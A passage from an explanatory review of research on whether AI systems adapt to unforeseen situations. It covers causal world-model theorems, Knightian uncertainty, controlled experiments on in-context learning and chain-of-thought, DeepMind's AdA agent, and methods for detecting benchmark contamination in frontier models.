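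If the regret is zero under every mixture of local interventions, the agent's decisions fully determine the causal model of all the variables that affect the payoff. If the regret is small, they determine an approximate model that may miss weak causal links and whose errors grow roughly in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under such interventions.

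The proof works by reading the model off the agent's decisions. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat patients without testing them for an infection. Treatment gains one point if the patient is infected and loses one if not. An observer wants to know how likely vaccinated patients are to be infected, but can only ask what the doctor would do:

1. If everyone is vaccinated, the doctor would not treat. If everyone is infected, the doctor would treat.
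2. The observer describes mixtures in which the first scenario holds with probability q and the second holds otherwise, and gradually raises q from 0 to 1.
3. The doctor stops treating when q passes 0.625. At that point the two options must be equally good, so a patient must be equally likely to be infected or not.
4. If p is the infection rate among vaccinated patients, then 0.625p + 0.375 = 0.5, so p is 20%.

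The observer then does the same for unvaccinated patients. If their rate comes out at 60%, the observer can conclude, without seeing any patients, that vaccination causally influences infection, because the scenarios set vaccination from outside.

The theorem requires that the variables include every common cause of the others, and that the best decision depend on the state of the environment. It has exceptions in finely balanced environments, but these would almost never arise by chance. The agent's decision also must not influence the variables that affect the payoff, which is true of classifying images but not of steering a robot. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work that extends the theorem to decisions that do influence these variables.

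One consequence is that some kinds of training data are insufficient in any amount. Data from a single unchanging environment often show that two variables are associated without showing which causes which. Unless something else establishes the causal direction, no algorithm can guarantee good decisions under all the interventions.

The main limit for unforeseen situations is that an intervention only changes a variable already in the model. Richens and Everitt give a change in the set of variables as an example of a shift that interventions do not naturally represent. An agent that could also cope with such changes would still need the causal model to cope with ordinary interventions, but the model would no longer be enough. For example, a model of a car engine that has variables for fuel and battery but none for the exhaust can't predict the effect of a potato in the tail pipe, though it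 can predict the effect of an empty tank.

### New goals in the same environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that have to achieve new goals in an environment that stays the same. A world model here is an estimate, for each state and action, of the probability of each possible next state. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other, and that the actual probabilities never change.

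A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate, δ, compares it with the best possible agent. If δ is 0.5, for example, it achieves every goal at least half as often as the best agent would. Anyone who knows how such an agent would act can then estimate each transition probability P with

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When a transition happens half the time, the error is at most 0.1 for an agent with δ = 0.5 and goals of up to 101 sub-goals, and at most 0.01 with goals of up to 10,001 sub-goals. An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore have learned a lot about its environment, even if it often fails.

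This proof also uses the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a stiff door succeed 70% of the time. The observer has it choose between two goals for its next ten attempts, succeeding at most k times or succeeding more than k times. The robot's first action commits it to one of them. If k is 3, a good agent will choose more than three successes. As k rises, "at most k" becomes more likely, and at k = 7 it becomes the better choice. The observer concludes that the door opens on about 70% of attempts. More attempts make this estimate more precise, but a less competent agent may switch slightly too early or too late.

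The result doesn't hold for agents that optimise only the next step. To choose the action most likely to open the door at once, a robot has to know which action is best but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices can reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if the agent always chooses optimally.

They also tested a version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents did not meet the theorem's main condition, because they failed completely at some goals of every length. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate expected from the theorem. The theorem requires the agent to see the full state of its environment. As its title indicates, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*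 (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it.

Both theorems are about what an agent's behaviour reveals, regardless of how the agent came to behave that way, so they don't help distinguish adaptation from preparation. A lookup table that held the best decision for every possible intervention would satisfy the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem, and an observer could extract a causal model from it in the same way.

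The theorems are more useful for designing tests. Success on one-step tasks is weak evidence that a system knows how its environment works, and goals that take many steps are a better check. In a simulation where the true probabilities are known, testers could also pose the either-or choices from the proof and look for transitions that the agent has got wrong. Those errors would suggest where it is likely to fail.

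Tests with new goals also can't replace tests in which the environment changes. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer always come on together when a robot presses a switch. The robot only needs to know that they come on together to achieve any goal that involves them. If somebody cuts the wire to the lamp, the robot also needs to know whether the buzzer gets its power through the lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

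### The Knightian argument

All these guarantees require somebody to describe the possible situations in advance, at least in outline. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where one can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where one can't. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that machine learning deals almost entirely with risk, because its standard formalisms exclude Knightian uncertainty.

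The main example is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The usual theory assumes that the agent will work in the environment it trained in. It divides the agent's experience into separate episodes, so it treats wear on a robot's motors in one episode as having no effect on the next. It also discounts later rewards, so with a typical discount factor of 0.99 per step, a disaster 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its full weight.

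Researchers have relaxed these assumptions, but Lehman and colleagues reply that the relaxed versions still rely on the experimenter to anticipate what might change. In robust reinforcement learning, the experimenter specifies how far the environment may vary. In meta-learning, an agent trains on many tasks to learn new ones quickly, but the experimenter chooses the range of tasks. After enough training, the agent's best strategy is to work out which familiar kind of task it faces and apply the solution it has already learned. It never has to learn how to handle an unfamiliar kind of task.

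They also think that generalising from familiar cases can be the wrong response to something new. Suppose an agent has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of their caps, and then finds an unknown species whose caps measure about the same as the edible ones. A neural network will probably classify the new mushroom as edible, but a sensible forager would leave it alone because it is unfamiliar. Optimising hard for foreseen risks can even leave an agent less able to handle unforeseen ones. An aircraft that carries just enough fuel for its route is slightly more efficient on a normal day but much more vulnerable when something unexpected happens.

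Lehman and colleagues contrast this with evolution, which has no formal model of risk. Zebra mussels from Europe reached the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread rapidly, though nothing had prepared them for North America. Lehman and colleagues attribute such robustness to a process they call diversify-and-filter. Evolution keeps producing varied organisms, each in effect a bet on how to survive. The organisms create new problems for one another, and those whose bets fail die out. This filtering has no time limit. Lehman and colleagues suggest that machine learning could adopt similar methods, instead of anticipating problems and training a single policy to solve them.

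The comparison is weaker than it looks, because zebra mussels were chosen as an example after they had succeeded. Their new home was also fresh water with food in it, so many of the conditions they relied on were still present. Evolution has mostly made life as a whole robust, and life continues when individuals and species die out. Trilobites lasted more than 200 million years before dying out. But the owner of a household robot wants that particular robot to cope. Still, the aircraft example shows that some preparation helps in situations nobody has listed, since spare fuel is useful in many different emergencies.

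Lehman and colleagues discussed two objections. The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction, arguing that people can be treated as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues replied that some events cannot be conceived of beforehand. A caveman, for example, had no basis for estimating when someone would invent the graphics processor. The other objection was that large language models are useful in many open-ended situations, although their training follows the standard formalisms. Lehman and colleagues accepted this, but attributed the models' success largely to training data so broad that few everyday situations are far from a familiar one. They expected the models to remain fragile in unforeseen situations, though they acknowledged that the failures of current models kept changing.

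One might also object that the field has not overlooked the problem. Dietterich (2024) notes in *AI in Open Worlds* that two presidential addresses to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence were about open worlds, Eric Horvitz's in 2008 and his own in 2016. The methods he lists include anomaly detection, which flags inputs unlike those seen before. Lehman and colleagues reply that detecting something new does not settle how a system should respond to it.

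Not all formalisms require probabilities. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple agent that can hold several hypotheses without assigning them probabilities. It chooses the action with the best worst case. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.4, while a risky one gives 0.9 if one hypothesis is true and 0.1 if the other is. An agent that weighted the hypotheses equally would expect 0.5 from the risky action and choose it. The infra-Bayesian agent would choose the safe action, because the risky one could give only 0.1. It had lower worst-case regret than standard agents in an environment with Knightian uncertainty.

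This answers part of the Knightian argument, because a system can choose sensibly among possibilities that have no probabilities. But the guarantee holds only in worlds that fit at least one of the system's hypotheses.

### An agent that discovers new states

Lehman and colleagues describe formalising unknown unknowns as "near-paradoxical". Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless proposed a mathematical model of them in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*. Their agent is at first aware of only some of the states of its environment. Like many reinforcement learning agents, it estimates how much reward to expect from each state it is aware of. When it reaches a state it was unaware of, it adds that state to its list, sets the new estimate to the average of its existing ones, and then revises it through experience.

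Zhu and colleagues proved a limit on the agent's total regret, which is the reward it loses over all its episodes by comparison with an agent that knew the best policy from the start. If there are S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, then, leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most about

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

For large T this grows only as the square root of T, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The first two terms are the same as for the algorithm that Zhu and colleagues adapted, which knows all the states from the beginning. The third term is the extra loss from starting without that knowledge. They describe the result as matching the best existing methods, but this holds only if H is no greater than A/S, so long episodes require far more actions than states. With 100 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, the third term is about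 14 times the first.

The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. Any action in any state must have some chance of leading directly to any other state. With 10,000 episodes of 10 steps and a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, that chance must be at least 0.4%. The agent is then likely to come across any given state within its first 100 episodes just by moving around. Zhu and colleagues also assume the "homeland condition", that undiscovered states are very probably no more valuable than the average known state. Without it, the average could underestimate a new state's value, and the agent might not explore that state enough.

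Every episode also begins from the same starting state, so an agent that reaches a disastrous state loses at most the rest of that episode's reward. The set of actions never changes, so a new state can't require a new kind of action. The total number of states is fixed, and the formula for the agent's exploration bonus uses that number, which includes states the agent has yet to discover.

The new states are unknown unknowns to the agent, so the model meets the system-centric standard. It does not meet the developer-aware standard, because Zhu and colleagues knew that new states would appear, limited their number, ensured that the agent would survive them and wrote in advance the rule for dealing with them.

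## How systems adapt during use: experiments with known training data

Zhu and colleagues wrote the rule that their agent follows when it reaches a new state. Language models and most current game-playing agents contain no such rule, so any ability to adapt during use must come from their training. A system may only be doing task recognition, where it works out which of its training tasks it is facing and applies what it already knows, or it may be doing task learning, where it works out how to do a task that was not among them. The two often look the same in a system's behaviour, but researchers can tell them apart if they create all the training data themselves, because they then know every task the system was trained on.

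### Four routes of adaptation

In in-context learning, a model adapts to examples in its input. If a user gives a language model the lines "sea: mer" and "dog: chien", followed by "house:", the examples influence its prediction of the next word. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, do not change, so the effect lasts only while the examples remain in the input. In this case the model probably just has to recognise French translation. It would have to learn the task if the examples followed an invented rule, such as giving each word's last two letters and then its number of vowels. Researchers can also swap the answers, so that "sea" goes with "chien" and "dog" with "mer". A model that only recognises tasks will tend to keep translating correctly despite the examples.

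Meta-learned exploration is a similar process in agents that act. Developers train an agent on many tasks and let it attempt each one several times without clearing its memory between attempts. The agent earns more reward if it uses early attempts to explore and later ones to exploit what it found. After training, its weights stay fixed, but it can still experiment in a new task and remember the results. An agent that was only selecting would use its first attempts just to identify which familiar kind of task it faced, as Lehman and colleagues expect of meta-learning. It could not use an observation that fitted none of the familiar kinds.

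Test-time training changes a system's weights during use. Suppose a puzzle comes with four worked examples and one question. The system hides one example, adjusts its weights to better predict the hidden answer from the other three, and repeats this for each example, often adding rotated or recoloured copies. It then answers the question with the adjusted weights and discards them before the next puzzle. Several strong entries in the ARC competitions used this method. The adjustment may teach the system something new, or it may only make an existing skill easier to trigger, as the 26-byte adjustment of Morris and colleagues probably did. If it only triggers existing skills, a very small adjustment should be enough, and the method should help little with puzzles that need an unfamiliar operation.

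A model can also adapt by reasoning in a chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer. If asked to continue 2, 6, 12, 20, it might first guess that the rule is to add 4, see that this gives 10 instead of 12, and try again. It might then find that multiplying each position by the next one fits all four numbers (1 × 2, 2 × 3, 3 × 4, 4 × 5), so the next number is 5 × 6, or 30. Here the model forms a hypothesis about the rule and tests it. A model that was only selecting would write steps that resembled familiar solutions. Its answers might not follow from those steps, and a failed check would not change what it did next.

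### When a transformer stops choosing from a list

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied a case where one can calculate exactly what a system that only selected would answer. They trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on linear regression. Each task is a hidden list w of eight numbers, and each input x is another list of eight numbers. The answer y is the sum of the products of matching entries in w and x, plus random noise. The transformer sees 16 inputs in sequence and must predict each answer from the earlier inputs and answers.

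Raventós and colleagues drew a fixed number of tasks, M, at random and trained the transformer only on those, with fresh inputs and noise each time. They then tested it on newly drawn tasks and compared its predictions with those of two formulas.

The first formula describes a selector, which assumes that the task is one of the M training tasks. It estimates w by a weighted average of them:

weight of task i ∝ exp(−(sum of its squared errors on the examples) / 2σ²)

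Here σ² is the noise variance, which was 0.25. This is Bayesian inference with the training tasks as the only possibilities, so no system can do better on those tasks.

The other formula is ridge regression:

estimate of w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X is the table of inputs so far, y is the list of their answers, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression finds the w that best fits the examples, with a slight pull towards zero. It is the best method if w can be any list of numbers from the bell-shaped distribution the researchers drew from, and it does not use the training tasks.

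The difference is easy to see if w is a single number, the slope of a line. Suppose the training tasks had slopes of 1 and −1, and the new task has a slope of 2. The first example is x = 1, y = 2. A slope of 1 misses by 1 and a slope of −1 misses by 3, so the selector gives almost all the weight to the slope of 1 and estimates 1.00. Further examples increase the weight on this wrong slope. Ridge regression estimates 2 / 1.25 = 1.6 after one such example and 1.97 after 16.

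With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the selector. Its error on the training tasks was close to the lowest possible, but its error on new tasks was well above ridge regression's. With more training tasks, it began to do much better than the selector on new tasks. With about 2¹⁵ (32,768) training tasks, its error on new tasks matched ridge regression's, while the selector's was still clearly higher.

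Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks by training for longer on the same set of tasks. More training made the transformer more like the selector below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it. The result above the threshold is surprising because the selector does better on the training objective. There, the transformer did slightly worse on its training tasks than the selector would have, but better on new tasks.

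Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer was still a selector, but one that could not store so many tasks precisely. They blurred a selector by replacing each training task with a cloud of similar ones. Even with the best amount of blur, this selector did worse on new tasks than the transformer. Quadrupling the training time of a smaller model did not move its threshold of about 2¹¹·⁵, or roughly 2,900 tasks, so too little training was not the explanation either.

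Dense coverage of the possible tasks can't explain the result, at least for longer lists. The threshold was about 2¹⁴ tasks for lists of 8 numbers, 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32, so it only doubled each time the length doubled, while the number of possible tasks grows far faster. Even if each of 32 numbers could take only two values, there would be more than 4 billion possible lists, compared with 65,536 training tasks.

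The transformer had therefore learned a general method for linear regression. Only the values of w were new in the test tasks, which Raventós and colleagues call "fundamentally new". Each task was still a linear regression, drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. The researchers knew that new values of w would come up, but not which ones.

### New families of task

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested whether such a method extends beyond the family of tasks it came from. They trained transformers on two families at once and drew a new function for every training sequence, so each family was varied. In one experiment, the answers depended on all 20 input numbers in one family and on only two of them in the other. After 16 examples, the model trained on both families was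 about as accurate on each as a model trained on that family alone, so it had learned to identify which family a sequence came from.

In another experiment, the families were straight lines and waves. The model predicted both well, so Yadlowsky and colleagues tested it on a line and a wave added together. Its predictions were reasonable when one dominated the sum, but erratic and inconsistent with the examples in the prompt when both contributed substantially. A model trained only on lines did somewhat better, finding roughly the best-fitting line.

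They also varied the frequency of the waves. The average frequency in training was 1, and fewer than one wave in 10 million had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model still did well on some frequencies that were rare in training, but its predictions broke down at more extreme frequencies.

These results are compatible with the threshold. A transformer can learn the method for one family of tasks by training on thousands of tasks from that family, but training on unlimited tasks from two families did not teach it to combine the two. A model trained on a thousand families might learn to handle a new family, just as a model trained on thousands of regressions learned to handle a new regression. Neither experiment tested this, and it is the more relevant question for language models, because their training text contains many kinds of task.

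### Chains of thought in controlled experiments

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues asked a similar question about reasoning. They trained language models from scratch on strings of letters and the two operations from the APPL example. Rotation moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and shifting moves the first letter to the end. Each training example gave a string and two operations to apply, followed by the intermediate result and the answer.

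The models got 100% of the test problems completely right when the pair of operations had appeared in training. When both operations had appeared in training but not as that pair, they got 0.01% right. When one or both operations were missing from training, they got none right.

In one of the errors, a model followed the pattern from its training instead of the instruction it was given. It had trained only on rotating and then shifting, and was told to rotate the string HUSP twice. It performed the first rotation correctly and wrote UHFC. A second rotation would have restored HUSP, but the model shifted the letters instead and answered HFCU.

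In another test, models trained to apply the two operations in one order had to apply them in the opposite order. They got 100% of the final answers right but none of the intermediate steps, because they had kept to the old order, which gives the same final result. A test that scored only the answers would have counted this as perfect generalisation. With a third operation, for which the order does matter, reversing the order reduced accuracy to zero.

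Changes in length had similar effects. Models trained on four-letter strings got no three-letter or five-letter strings right, often because they added or dropped letters to make the length four. They did better if the training text came in segments of varying length. Random insertions, deletions and replacements in the prompt also lowered accuracy, and insertions lowered it most.

A little further training fixed some of the failures. The models quickly learned a previously unseen pair of operations when it made up about 0.015% of the new training examples. On unfamiliar strings, they improved much only if the new examples were close to the test strings. This training took place before the test, but it works by the same mechanism as test-time training. The results therefore suggest that a few weight updates can teach a model something new, but only close to the examples it was updated on.

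Some of the zeros are weak evidence about reasoning, because the prompt identifies an operation only by a label, and a person who had never seen the second operation could not perform it either. The failure with new pairs of familiar operations is more informative, but the training here contained at most three different pairs. That is very low diversity by the standard of the regression experiments, so one would expect the model to learn only a short list of patterns.

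### Objections about scale and synthetic data

Goedecke's blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* made three objections to the paper. First, the model had only about 600,000 parameters, which he considered far too few for reasoning. Second, he argued that the task was computation rather than reasoning, because it consisted of applying fixed operations. It gave the model no occasion to consider alternatives or abandon a wrong approach, which current reasoning models constantly do. Third, the paper made no comparison with people, who also reason badly outside the fields they know.

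In a later version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues respond to the objection about size. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and found the same pattern. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on two-step problems. The table gives the share of problems each model got completely right.

| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of operations from training | 100% | 100% |
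| New pair of familiar operations | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| Pair with an unfamiliar operation | 0% | 0% |
| One step instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps instead of two | 0% | 0.3% |
| Familiar problem, 5% noise in the prompt | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| Familiar problem, 30% noise in the prompt | 1.1% | 0.2% |

Small size was therefore not the only cause. But the models were fine-tuned on about 3 million narrow examples (24,000 steps of 128 each), which may have trained them not to use more flexible methods they already had.

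Goedecke's point about computation still stands, since the larger models did the same task. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their strings may lack the richness, ambiguity and variety of natural language. The comparison with people matters for whether one calls the process reasoning, but the models did not adapt, regardless of how people would have done.

### Longer chains from short ones

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, obtained a very different result on similar tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on sequences of Greek letters with five operations, such as reversing the sequence or duplicating letters. A model trained only on three-step problems solved 99.3% of new three-step problems and 79.3% of nine-step ones. A model trained to answer without intermediate steps solved 75.9% of the three-step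 problems and 5.1% of the nine-step ones.

In another experiment, they showed the model one of the operations only on its own, never combined with others. Accuracy on nine-step problems was still between 66.7% and 87.1%, depending on the operation. Zhao and colleagues' models had failed at combinations that were in some ways easier.

Liang and colleagues attribute their result to the way the model writes its steps. Each step records the current sequence and the operations still to do, so a nine-step problem becomes nine one-step problems of a familiar kind. They proved that the expected error on the whole problem is then at most a constant times the sum of the expected errors on the steps. The constant doesn't depend on the number of steps. The bound requires each step to contain all the information the next one needs. When they left out some of that information, average accuracy on seven-step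 problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

Some steps of a long problem were evidently less familiar than those of a short one. The model solved 99.3% of the three-step problems, which implies an accuracy of about 99.8% per step. At that rate it would have solved 98% of the nine-step problems, but it solved only 79%. One possible reason is that a nine-step problem starts with a longer list of operations than any in training.

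Pretraining alone can't account for the difference between the two studies, because Qwen3-14B was also pretrained and still failed in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The variety of the training problems and the format of the steps are more likely causes. Five operations can form 125 different three-step sequences, compared with three pairs or fewer in the earlier study. No experiment has yet varied these factors separately on the same task. The pretraining data of Qwen3-4B are not fully known, so it may already have been trained on similar operations.

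Training on chains of thought can also help for reasons unrelated to their correctness. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters got better at mathematics and programming after training on chains from stronger models that all ended in wrong answers. In some cases they improved more than with human-written solutions. One proposed reason is that the stronger models' text was closer to what the smaller models would have written themselves. Rewording the human solutions in a model's style also helped. A chain with a wrong answer may still contain many correct steps. The training may also have brought out an ability the models already had, so this kind of improvement is weak evidence that they learned a new way to reason.

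### Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) reports the largest controlled experiment on meta-learned exploration. Its agent, AdA, acts in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with objects of four shapes and three colours. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a purple cube, both might vanish and a black cube appear. Some rules are hidden from the agent, and some lead to dead ends by destroying objects it needs.

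The generator can produce more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. The team created a pool of 25 billion and used an automatic curriculum to choose those that were neither too easy nor too hard for AdA at each stage. During training, AdA had between one and six attempts at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after each attempt, but AdA kept its memory.

The main test used 1,000 tasks from the same generator, with new layouts and combinations of goals and rules that were not in the training pool. AdA's weights stayed fixed, but its score on over 80% of the tasks still rose with more attempts. It kept improving with up to 13 attempts, more than it ever had in training.

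The team also wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand. In one, the agent has to hold a black cube that doesn't exist at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects, and another destroys objects that the agent needs. AdA tried different combinations until it found the one that worked, and took a more direct route on later attempts. It can't have stored the answer in advance, because the rules that mattered were hidden and differed from task to task. But it had practised this kind of experiment on an enormous number of other tasks.

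For comparison, 100 people played the same 30 tasks after 23 practice tasks. A person's memory can't be reset, so each player did a given task only once, with a fixed number of attempts between one and eight. Median scores rose with the number of attempts for both AdA and the human players, and AdA's rose at least as steeply on most tasks. AdA's scores were also higher overall, but some players reported lag, so the rate of improvement is the fairer comparison.

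People succeeded at a few tasks that AdA failed. One required the player to use one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. AdA therefore had little practice at this in training, whereas people could draw on experience from outside the game.

The 1,000 test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, partly because AdA could not have processed any others. It receives goals and rules as numbers that stand for a fixed list of shapes, colours and relations, such as "near" and "touching", so a rule about temperature could not be expressed. Training also required billions of tasks, which only an automatic generator could supply, and holding back some of that generator's tasks is the natural way to check that training has worked. The hand-written tasks used the same list, and the team chose some of AdA's training settings based on its scores on them. The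 test tasks therefore met the system-centric standard but not the developer-aware one.

AdA's fast adaptation also depended on a very long period of training. It trained for 100 billion steps, which at its rate of 7.5 observations a second is about 420 years of play. The variety of tasks mattered too. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than those trained on 200 million, and the gain was greater for the larger model.

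Some newer agents can play games that did not come from the same generator as their training tasks. DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, uses one of the company's Gemini language models and follows instructions in commercial video games. It can carry out tasks in games that were not part of its gameplay training, including a research version of Minecraft. This is a wider test than AdA's, but the training data are no longer fully known. Gemini's training data almost certainly included a great deal about Minecraft, so the game was not new to the system as a whole.

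### What the results mean for frontier models

When researchers know all the training data, they can rule out contamination and compare a system's behaviour with that of an ideal selector. This allowed Raventós and colleagues to show that a transformer can acquire a general method from a limited list of tasks, which refutes the claim that transformers can only recombine stored examples. Zhao and colleagues showed that a model can solve familiar problems with perfect accuracy and well-formed reasoning steps, yet fail almost completely on slightly different ones. To judge which result is the better guide to a particular frontier model, we would need to know how varied its training was.

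Nobody can yet usefully measure the variety of tasks in a language model's training text. In the regression experiments, each task is a list of numbers, so researchers can count the tasks exactly. Raventós and colleagues note that it is much less clear how to divide a large body of text into tasks. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to bring their experiment closer to language modelling by turning the numbers into tokens, but the model barely learned. A frontier model may also be far above the variety threshold for some kinds of problem and far below it for others.

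In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt, but in July Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that it was still unclear how to interpret what such models are doing. Experiments on small models trained on letter strings can't show what a frontier model can't do, but they do show which observations would help, such as whether the answer follows from the written steps and whether the model stays accurate when the order of operations changes. Outsiders can check both without access to the training data.

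## Testing models whose training data cannot be inspected

Companies rarely publish the training data for their frontier models. Raventós and colleagues could list the regression tasks their models were trained on, but outsiders testing a frontier model have no such list, so they have to infer from its behaviour whether a test was new to it.

### Detecting contamination

One sign of contamination is that a model scores higher on a public test than on a new test of the same kind. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) notes that some models scored up to 8% higher on GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems, than on GSM1k, which researchers wrote to match its style and difficulty. Reordering the options of multiple-choice questions can also reveal memorisation, because a model that had memorised "the answer is C" would fail once the right option moved to B. *EsoLang-Bench* cites a study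 in which such reordering cut accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by up to 13%.

In 2024 Yonatan Oren and colleagues devised a way to detect whether a test file was in a model's training data without writing new questions. The order of questions in a test file is usually arbitrary, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should assign the published order no higher a probability than a shuffled one. Suppose researchers compare the published order with 99 random shuffles and the model assigns the published order the highest probability. This would happen by chance only once in 100 times, so it is good evidence that the file was in the training data. The method requires access to the probabilities a model assigns to text, which many companies don't provide. It also misses questions that entered the training data one at a time or in different words.

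A model can pass all these checks and still have trained on many problems like those in the test. A developer could generate a million school maths problems about shopping and train journeys, none of which appear in GSM8K or GSM1k. Training on them would raise scores on both tests equally and leave no preference for the published order. Olmo 3 gained in much the same way on the MuSR problems that Spiesberger and colleagues held out. A clean test set therefore rules out contamination but not dense coverage of similar problems. To make such coverage less likely, testers have to use problems further from what a model probably trained on.

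### Altered versions of familiar tasks

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tests models on counterfactual tasks, which keep the procedure of a familiar task but change one of its usual assumptions. For example, people normally add in base 10, where a column carries at ten. In base 9 it carries at nine, so 45 + 37 is 83 instead of 82. A model that has learned a general procedure for addition should do about as well in either base, while a model that relies on having seen base-10 sums should do much worse in base 9.

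Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, got all of 1,000 two-digit sums right in base 10 but only 23.4% in base 9. When prompted to think step by step, it got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. In other tests, it correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of Python programs, but only 24.8% when told that the language numbered list items from 1 instead of 0. It found the main subject and verb in 88% of ordinary English sentences, and in 63% to 68% of sentences from made-up versions of English with a different word order.

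The four models in the study consistently did worse on the altered versions of the 11 tasks, but usually better than chance. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

A model may score lower on an altered task because it misunderstood the instruction, not because it had been reciting. Wu and colleagues therefore added a simple comprehension check. For base-9 addition, they gave the model a number and asked for the next one (after 28 comes 30). GPT-4 got 90% of these right, so it mostly understood the base but still couldn't reliably add in it.

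The altered task may also be harder in itself. A musician asked to name a note of a tune in an unusual key may recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. A comprehension check can't rule this out, because it is easier than the task. Researchers need a control condition, a second version of the task that differs only in familiarity or only in difficulty.

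Base 8 works as a control for base 9. Adding in base 8 is no easier, but programmers use base 8 far more often. GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 when it answered directly, compared with 23.4% in base 9. Added difficulty can't explain that gap, but familiarity can. GPT-4 could add in base 9, however. Its score rose from 38.6% to 88.4% when it reasoned step by step after 16 worked examples. It may have learned from the examples, or they may only have brought out an ability it already had.

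Sometimes the control shows that difficulty is responsible for the lower score. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) uses "counterfactual" in the stricter sense of what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose a program adds a secret number to its input, and the input 5 gave 12. To work out what the input 8 would have given, a model must first infer that the secret number is 7. The control version uses the same program but reveals the number. On programming problems, reasoning models such as o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect on the control version but scored less than half on the counterfactual one. Because the programs were the same, the gap probably came from the extra inference.

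Human participants can also help to check whether an altered task is reasonable. *Response* (2023) gave people and GPT-3 letter analogies like "abc is to abd as ijk is to what?", but with an invented alphabet, and used the human results only to confirm that the problems were valid. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) added comprehension checks for rearranged alphabets, and the GPT models generally passed them. Webb, Holyoak and Lu, who made the original claim that models can reason by analogy, replied to their critics in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) with evidence that models can solve problems in rearranged alphabets too.

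### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made smaller changes. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, filled in each template in 50 ways, and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems. Most models did somewhat worse than on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names, and adding a further condition to a problem lowered it again. Scores also varied between the 50 versions of the test. Gemma2-9B scored over 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst.

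The largest drops came from adding an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65% on such problems. Some models did no better after seeing eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

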